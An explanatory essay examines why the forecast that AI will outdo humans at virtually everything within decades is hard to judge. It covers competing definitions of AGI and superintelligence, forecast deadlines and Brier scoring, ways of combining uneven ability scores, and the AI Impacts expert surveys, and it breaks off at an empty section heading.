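# Why it is hard to judge the claim that AI will outsmart humans at virtually everything within decades

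## What does the claim say, and how is a forecast like it judged?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people need their minds to do, such as writing, reasoning, planning or recognising a face. Most of the systems in the news are large language models, programs that learn the patterns of language from enormous amounts of text. Companies increasingly run them as agents, which carry out a job step by step instead of only answering a question. The claim that AI will outsmart humans at virtually everything within decades is a forecast of how capable AI will become.

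Such forecasts are nearly as old as the field. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do", and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists his prediction among many that failed. Executives at the leading AI companies now make similar claims, as does Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technique behind language models. Doubters have been surprised too. The latest panel of AI100, a Stanford study that assesses the field every five years, concluded that few people had foreseen where AI would stand today, as Smith reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026).

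### Four parts, read loosely or strictly

Anyone checking the claim has to decide which systems count as AI, what "outsmart" means, how much "virtually everything" covers and when "within decades" ends. Each of these terms can be read loosely or strictly.

| Part of the claim | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Any mix of programs, with human help | One system working unaided |
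| "Outsmart" | Matches a typical adult | Clearly beats the best person in each field |
| "Virtually everything" | Most office tasks | Practically every task, physical work included |
| "Within decades" | Some time this century | By a fixed date, such as the end of 2050 |

Each of the claim's four parts can be read in two ways, which makes sixteen different claims, and a person can sensibly accept some and reject others. The loosest may already be true. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT was in some big sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", because hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day. No single human has that kind of power, but few people who worry about machines outsmarting us mean power that comes from having many users.

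Judging whether AI can "outsmart" humans requires specifying which humans to compare it with. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke of AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" (quoted by the technologist Glenn Lockwood). If "almost all humans" means 99%, about 80 million of the world's eight billion people would still be smarter than the AI. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* sets a higher bar, describing AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can use every tool available to a person working at a computer. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that AI matching human performance at all tasks is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that superintelligence goes far beyond it. Other authors define these terms differently.

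Researchers also disagree about whether language models think at all. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a 2026 exchange in which Hinton said that researchers were creating new beings and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that they were creating "interactive fiction". This dispute matters a good deal for ethics but much less here, because most versions of the claim concern what a system can do. A machine that proves theorems faster than any mathematician has outdone the mathematicians whether or not it experiences anything.

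The words "virtually everything" matter most in the claim, because current systems are so uneven. OpenAI says these systems outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but are "spikey", with serious weaknesses. Companies usually report such strengths as scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A score measures how well a system did on those tasks, and anyone who uses it as evidence about the rest of human work still has to argue that the result carries over.

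The claim's scope also narrows and widens as people repeat it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, opens by describing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "Cognitive" excludes the physical work of plumbers and nurses, which Simon's "any work" had included. Bloomberg Law's news report *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) refers only to AI that is "vastly more capable than humans", without specifying the tasks.

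The Statement's signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This is not a forecast either, though readers easily take it for one. The introduction uses the phrase "in the coming decade", but to describe the stated goal of many leading companies. Someone could sign while believing that those companies will fail for another fifty years.

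### Which date, and the date of what?

Hinton's statements show why a forecast's deadline needs careful reading. In a television interview with BNN Bloomberg (2024), he gave "a 50-50 chance" that AI would become more intelligent than people in the next 20 years, or by 2044. In April 2025 he gave a range of 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044. The trade site PPC Land called this a significant acceleration from his estimates two years earlier, but the range ends in the same year as his 2024 forecast. By mid-2026, according to Lichtenberg, he was predicting that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and that something like an Einstein might take up to 20 years. That November he told an audience in Toronto that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, but Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports no number of years from him.

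Converting a phrase like "within 20 years" into a calendar year right away helps in judging the forecast. If someone said it in 2024, the deadline is 2044. Without a fixed year, people can repeat the phrase and move the deadline back indefinitely.

A forecast must also specify which event its date refers to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people mean by AI "timelines", including when a system with certain abilities is built, when it affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could happen years apart. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely be built in 2026–2027. In 2026, again as quoted by Lockwood, he expected AI capable of most or all jobs in "much less than 5 years" and allowed another one to five years for it to spread into actual office work. Altman's essay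 gives no deadline to check. He wrote that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence".

Current forecasts are up to 89 years apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, cites survey medians of 2047 for machines better than people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all labor.

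A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. People often confuse it with the single most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. To see how the two can differ, suppose a forecaster gives 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and 6% to 2031, with the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, because the running total is only 45% at the end of 2030 and passes 50% in 2031. If superhuman AI doesn't arrive in 2027, that counts little against this forecaster, who gave that outcome 85%.

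### Scoring a probability

A forecast that gives an event an 85% chance is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Forecasters therefore look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who gives each of a hundred events a 90% chance is well calibrated if about ninety happen and overconfident if only sixty do.

A forecaster can be well calibrated by knowing only the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. Where rain falls on 30 days in 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A better forecaster, equally well calibrated but far more informative, might say 90% on 20 of the 100 days, with rain on 18 of them, and 15% on the other 80, with rain on 12.

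The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, picks up the difference. For one yes-or-no event it is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast made with certainty that turns out wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all events. In the rain example, the base-rate forecaster averages 0.21 and the more discriminating one averages 0.12.

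The score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, a forecaster who announces *p* can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 20% but says 50% to sound moderate worsens their expected score from 0.16 to 0.25.

Suppose two people read the claim in the same strict way and use the same deadline, the end of 2050. A gives it a 90% chance and B gives it 20%. If the event happens, A scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and B scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it does not, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.04. Either way, one of them scores much better, and the result is evidence about whose view of this one question was more accurate. The event is 4.5 times as likely on A's view as on B's, and its absence is eight times as likely on B's view as on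 A's. But one result cannot show who was well calibrated, because events that a perfectly calibrated person puts at 20% still happen one time in five.

To find out, an observer would need dozens of forecasts from each of them, on questions that have since closed. Such records exist for weather and elections, but mostly not for AGI. Sarma and colleagues, in a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Public scorecards are still small. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), another anonymous site, had settled five of the eleven forecasts it tracks, and one of the five had come true. Its makers pick the loudest predictions, so 20% is a poor base rate for AI forecasts in general. The Archive of Incorrect AI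 Predictions is even less suitable for estimating a base rate, because it is designed to list only failed and still-open predictions.

### What a deadline does to the evidence

A claim that AI will reach an agreed standard by 2050 could be proved true early, but it can't be proved false until 2050 ends. If AI that meets the standard appears in 2031, the claim is settled that year. Simon's critics could call his twenty-year prediction implausible in 1975 or 1984, but they could not call it refuted until the end of 1985. Predictions with short deadlines can be judged sooner. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger could mark that prediction as missed as soon as the year was over.

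So for most of its life a long-range forecast is either confirmed or open, and its supporters never have to record a loss. That does not make the passing years worthless as evidence. Suppose A and B each spread their probability evenly over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050. If nothing has happened by the end of 2038, A has used up 45 of the 90 points, and the updated figure is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82%. B falls from 20% to 11%. Twelve years of waiting have cost A only eight points. At the end of 2049, with one year left, A should be down to about 27%. Most of the fall comes late, which is why people who made such a forecast can remain confident for a long time without being unreasonable. (A forecaster who had put most of the probability on the early years would have to come down sooner.)

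Forecasters can be judged sooner if they also predict intermediate steps. *AI 2027* included numerical predictions for 2025, and in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on them had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, later raising the figure to about 75%. Both graders had helped write the scenario, but to their credit they published a result that went against them. The grading measures the pace of progress so far. It is weaker evidence of whether that progress will lead to superhuman AI, because a forecaster can get the early steps right and the ending wrong.

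### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about the claim are often asking different questions. One asks whether it is true, another whether the evidence supports it, and a third whether it is precise enough for either question to have an answer. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The prediction was precise but false, because no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until Deep Blue did in 1997. Without the deadline, it would have been true. Altman's phrase "close to building digital superintelligence" sets no deadline, so it can't be shown false in this way, and for the same reason it deserves little credit as a forecast.

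How well a forecast is supported depends on the evidence available when it was made. A lucky guess can come true without support, and a careful forecast of 80% can be well supported even if the event doesn't happen, as should be the case about one time in five. Hinton, who has given many dates, has also compared prediction to driving in fog, telling Senator Bernie Sanders, as Fortune reports, that "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen". If he is right, that weakens the support for a confident no as much as for a confident yes. Someone who finds the evidence too thin for A's 90% doesn't yet have a reason to accept B's 20%, because a claim that is hard to judge isn't necessarily unlikely.

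## What would count as outsmarting humans at virtually everything?

Herbert Simon set the standard as "any work a man can do," without mentioning intelligence. Later forecasters mostly talk about AGI, which matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks, or superintelligence, which clearly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers have tried to define these ideas precisely by goals achieved, speed of learning, paid work and mental tests, but a machine could meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

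### Definitions that start from intelligence itself

The most general definition of intelligence doesn't refer to humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula. An agent is anything that observes and acts, and an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a bet on two coins.

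Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

Here π is the agent and V is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score. An environment with an 8-bit description has a weight of 1/256, and an 18-bit one has about a thousandth of that. An agent therefore scores well by earning reward in many environments, especially simple ones. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward.

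Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To be sure of K, one would have to run every shorter program to show that none gives the same description, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but can't establish how close it is.

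The score also depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language in which the environments are described. Suppose agent A gets full reward in environment X and none in Y, and agent B does the reverse. If X takes 10 bits to describe and Y takes 12, A scores higher across the two. In another language, X might take 13 bits and Y 11, and B would score higher. Legg and Hutter accept this, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the language is simple. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

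A more basic difficulty for the claim about outsmarting humans is that a machine could beat people on this formula and still be very bad at running a school. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. By this definition, if two chess beginners start with the same knowledge and practise for a hundred hours, the one who ends up playing better is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Anyone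 applying the definition still has to choose the scope of tasks and find a way to compare a child's experience with that of a model trained on a large part of the internet.

The claim's meaning depends on whether outsmarting humans means having more skill or learning more efficiently. An AI that beat every lawyer after training on thousands of lifetimes of legal work would have outdone them in the way that matters to clients. But by Chollet's measure it might still be less intelligent than a law student, because the student learns from far less experience.

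### Definitions that start from human performance

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Whether an AI meets this definition depends on how "most" is measured. Suppose an AI outperforms people in 60 of an economy's 100 occupations, and those 60 account for 40% of all wages. It meets the definition if "most" refers to occupations, but not if it refers to pay. Pay is also an awkward measure because automation changes how much each job counts. Once software does a job very cheaply, that job makes up less of the economy's valuable work, and the test depends more on the jobs people still do.

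In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) add that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. Microsoft and OpenAI have reportedly used an even more commercial test for AGI, $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

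Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system can reach each level narrowly, on one kind of task, or generally, on most cognitive tasks. The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT "Emerging" as a general system and thought OpenAI's definition fitted the "Virtuoso" level best.

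The scale defines depth exactly but leaves breadth vague. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or say how many of them a system must master. They expect the required share to be very high but hesitate to name a figure such as 90%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scale for treating breadth as yes-or-no and proposed five degrees of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide cognition into ten domains, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Three domains cover what a person has learned: mathematics, literacy and general knowledge. Another three cover memory: holding information in mind, storing it for the long term and retrieving it later. The other four are sight, hearing, speed and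 reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

Each domain contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, and the scores do not measure their successors' abilities.

The total score depends heavily on weighting all ten domains equally. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories and averaged about 63% in the other nine domains. If long-term storage counted for 30% of the total and the other domains split the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, makes the related criticism that although outsiders fixed the psychological theory long ago, whoever adapts it to machines still chooses the weights,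 the memory conditions and the rule for combining scores. The phrase "well-educated adult" is also a little misleading because, as Hendrycks and colleagues explain, 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, which is far more than having a college degree.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes collecting human scores instead of assuming them. It uses its own list of ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same unpublished tests as the AI, under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the AI beats in each faculty.

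One pattern they single out is a system above the human median in all ten faculties. This is a harder standard than matching a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share is larger, but it is certainly below half. A machine could therefore pass a test that most humans would fail and still be far behind the best human in every faculty.

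### Which humans, which tasks and at what price?

"Humans" can mean a typical adult, the world's best specialist or everyone working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AGI at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks. It says a superintelligence must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. With twenty thousand experts, that would mean outdoing 200,000 person-years of work in about a year. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI has set the bar even higher, at AI more intelligent than all humans combined.

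| Standard | Whom the AI has to match or beat | At what |
|---|---|---|
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | The median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains |
| "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" (listed by Sarma and colleagues) | The best professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence (Morris and colleagues) | Every individual human | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
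| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence (OpenAI, in Fortune) | All humans put together | Unspecified |

Authors define the same labels differently. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes, in a table of sample definitions, one that puts AGI at the point where AI performs all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans". Most of the other authors would call that superintelligence. Two people who both forecast "AGI by 2035" may be using definitions several rows apart in the table.

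The human standard also changes, because people with better tools can do more. In the extreme case, they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by giving their imaginary experts only the technology of 2010. Morris and colleagues would let the choice of tools depend on the task. They point out that comparing a self-driving car with a person who drives without any modern safety aids isn't very informative.

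Physical work is the largest thing a definition can include or leave out. Morris and colleagues say that physical skills make a system more general but aren't required for AGI, and Hendrycks and colleagues exclude them to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Both choices are sensible for a theory of intelligence, but they make a big difference to a forecast, because a system can satisfy either definition without being able to change a bandage or fix a boiler. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people.

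Requiring AI to do the work "more affordably" than humans can delay the date by years. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. If a human expert charges $15,000 for that job, AI already matches the expert on ability but would take eight years to match the expert on price, even if its abilities stayed the same. In the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, the subject of the next section, machines have to be cheaper than human workers. Speed raises the same issue. Burnell and colleagues note that an AI that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, so they would measure speed alongside the ten faculties.

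A forecaster must also decide whether AI counts as outsmarting humans once it has an ability or only once people are using it. Morris and colleagues want definitions to rest on what a system can do, since laws or public unease could keep a capable system out of use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The capability comes first, but it is harder for outsiders to verify, because a laboratory test may not show how a system handles messy real work.

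Even "can do" is ambiguous. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same AI can give very different results when it repeats a task. One success in a hundred attempts is enough for a mathematical proof, provided someone can tell which attempt succeeded, but that rate would be unacceptable in surgery.

### How should uneven abilities be combined?

Suppose two AI systems take tests in ten domains, each marked out of 100. System A scores 90 in nine domains and 0 in the last, while System B scores 75 in all ten. A has the higher average, 81 against 75, but B ranks higher if we judge each system by its lowest score, which is 75 for B and 0 for A.

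These are two ends of a range of rules. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, describes the range with the generalised mean of *n* scores:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number *p* controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores, which is zero if any score is zero. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more heavily, and as *p* falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. In the example, even a moderate penalty for unevenness reverses A's lead. The two tie at a *p* of about 0.58, and at p = 0.5 A scores 72.9 while B still scores 75.

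Fourati applied the formula to Hendrycks and colleagues' published domain scores. GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average (one percentage point above the published total), 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. Averaging over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 gives 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% depends on how Fourati treats zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage, which should make its geometric mean zero as well, but Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were 1% of a full score, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%. Fourati also points out that the 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning test, where two versions scored roughly 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the measure, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident. Even so, the same ten scores can put a system more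 than halfway to AGI or very far from it, depending on how they are combined.

Which rule is right depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they can for long. Developers compensate for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text to read afresh each time, and Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. They also warn that a system could score 90% in total and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia. On the other hand, people with poor memories keep notebooks, and an employer who gets good work seldom asks whether the worker remembered the facts or looked them up. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that a model then seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

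The phrase "virtually everything" describes a share of tasks, which suggests another rule, counting how many domains a system passes. With a pass mark of 70, B passes all ten and A passes nine. With a pass mark of 80, A still passes nine and B passes none. Counting avoids the trade-offs of an average, but the result depends on where the pass mark is set, which again raises the question of which humans to compare with.

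### Is human-level AI a coherent idea?

Some critics conclude that AGI is not a threshold, because if AI's abilities are uneven, there is no single moment when it "reaches human level". It passed people at arithmetic generations ago and may pass them at plumbing much later. Genewein and colleagues, who use the term AGI, expect the first system that qualifies to be superhuman at many tasks already. Fortune adds that researchers have no accepted definition of intelligence, so "more intelligent than a human" may not describe a definite quantity.

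This is a good objection to treating intelligence as a single rising level, but not to the claim that AI will be better at every task. Checking that claim requires comparing the AI with the chosen humans on each task, without combining scores or deciding how much music matters compared with algebra. If the AI wins every comparison, it is ahead under any sensible weighting, however uneven its abilities are.

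Even a coherent threshold can be unimportant. Suppose humans score 50 in each of ten domains and an AI scores 95 in nine of them and 49 in the tenth. Gaining two points in the tenth would take the AI past the threshold but barely change how useful or dangerous it is. Most of the consequences would have come before the AI met the definition. This is a reason to track particular abilities as well as the threshold, but it has no bearing on whether AI will cross that threshold.

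Requiring AI to beat humans at every task is too strict, because it would fail on trivial exceptions such as being a human witness at a wedding. "Virtually every task" is harder to apply, because it requires counting tasks, and there is no natural way to divide work into tasks. If AI wins at 95 of 100 tasks, it scores 95%. If a critic then splits each of the other five into ten smaller tasks, on the ground that "nursing", say, is really many jobs, AI wins at 95 of 145, or 66%, with the same abilities. An enthusiast could raise the score by splitting the tasks at which AI wins.

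Morris and colleagues think it is impossible to list everything a general intelligence can do. They suggest a growing list of tasks, to which people can add any they think the system will fail. Failing a single task that people can typically do would be enough to disqualify an AI from a given level of general intelligence. In their view, a system has passed for practical purposes once any failures testers haven't found are too specialised or atypical to matter. People would still argue about borderline cases, but it would be hard to dismiss a system that kept passing after people had spent years adding tasks meant to make it fail.

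### Does human-level AI already exist?

In February 2026 four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in the journal Nature that AGI had already arrived. They began with a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In their view, such a system need not be perfect or master every subject, since no person does either. They also held that it need not work like a brain or exceed human ability.

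Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, sets out the evidence in three tiers. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, as in the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, where a machine tries to pass as human. In a March 2025 study at the same university, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third, superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. The article's four authors said the best language models had reached the first two tiers. Since then, AI has produced mathematics that very few people could. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

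Many of the philosophers who commented under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* disagreed. Tim Maudlin objected that good answers can't establish intelligence, because a big enough look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible input, would give good answers without being intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible messages of 100 words and the visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin grants this and says it doesn't affect the conceptual point, which seems right. But the point concerns whether a machine deserves the word "intelligent", and a forecast that machines will outperform people can come true whether or not they deserve it.

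Daniel Story's complaint is more relevant to the forecast. The four authors define AGI by what humans can do, yet when critics mention tasks that require a body, the authors dismiss that requirement as human-centred bias. Story finds this puzzling because the definition was already human-centred. Will Conner pressed them on agency. They accept that language models don't set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A system like that may well be intelligent, but it isn't one of the "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's charter, and it couldn't do most jobs unaided.

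The four authors had argued that a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays just as well as one who took only one. Another commenter, Elisa Freschi, replied that the gap between a child's few examples and a model's billions is too large to treat as a difference in speed. By Chollet's distinction, the authors are right if AGI is about present skill, but Freschi's point matters more for work that nobody has done before, where a learner that needs many examples has none to draw on.

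The difference in evidence doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues also compared AI with human adults, a few months earlier, and put GPT-5 at 57%. They require ability in all ten of their domains, so a system that can't store new memories falls short. Chen and colleagues ask whether we would call a person with the same abilities generally intelligent, and we do describe people with severe amnesia that way. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the Nature article slides from "general intelligence" to the label AGI, and concludes that the question itself is the bigger problem. Someone can accept the article's whole argument and still think AI is decades away from beating the best humans at virtually everything, because the argument explicitly doesn't require AI to do so.

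The article also suggests that some of its opponents demand more of machines than of people. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost", whose criteria change each time AI masters something that seemed to require human intelligence. Some evidence supports this view. Smith reports that the latest AI100 panel lists mathematics, software development and the creative industries among the fields that people had believed to be beyond AI's reach.

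Dropping a test can be fair, though. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue showed that it doesn't, so there was good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general ability. Morris and colleagues say something similar about Turing's test, which in practice has often shown how easy people are to fool. It would be unfair to say in advance that success at some task would be enough, and then to reject the test because a machine passed it. Those who expect AGI soon can also shift the threshold by lowering it, for instance by leaving out the physical work that Simon's forecast had included.

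A critic can answer the charge by writing down the standard beforehand. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, named five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. AI now does the last of these. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Cooking still requires a robot, but under Morris and colleagues' definition, an AI could fail at it and still be AGI.

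## Why do expert surveys give such different dates?

AI researchers give dates decades apart even when a survey uses the same definition for everyone. Much of the difference comes from the wording of the questions and from the arithmetic that combines thousands of answers into one date.

The longest-running of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts first ran in 2016. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

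### One survey, two dates

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. It asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about the "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. It told both groups to consider "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

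| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 69 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is odd, because a job is made up of tasks. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do everything in a nurse's job, including fitting the tasks together. So FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Its wording is even slightly easier to satisfy, since it only requires that machines "could be built". Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what accounts for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the two forecasts hard to believe together, because they imply two human generations in which AI does AI research better and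 more cheaply than people but still can't do some other jobs.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered the one about HLMI and 774 the one about FAOL. The gap therefore doesn't mean that individual researchers contradicted themselves. Random groups of that size should hold much the same views on average, so the questions themselves must have caused the gap.

One difference is that respondents were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" for the HLMI question but not for the FAOL question. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 data and finds that the combined forecast for FAOL reaches 20% only in 2051, when the forecast for HLMI is already above 50%. For the difference in wording to explain the whole gap, respondents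 would have to see at least a 60% chance that disruption would prevent full automation by then (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

The other difference seems more important. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could take over four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a midwife or a diplomat is likely to give a later date than someone who reads "every task" in the abstract. These earlier questions could distort the estimate by making people focus on one difficult job, or improve it by reminding them of difficult tasks they would otherwise overlook.

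Some readers explain the gap by saying that FAOL includes the time employers take to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The instruction about feasibility rules out this reading, but if reviewers can read the question that way, some respondents may have too.

The choice between the two dates matters because most people hear only one of them. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and the other 13 gave neither. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts had already described its own headline as "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers.

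### How far have the dates moved?

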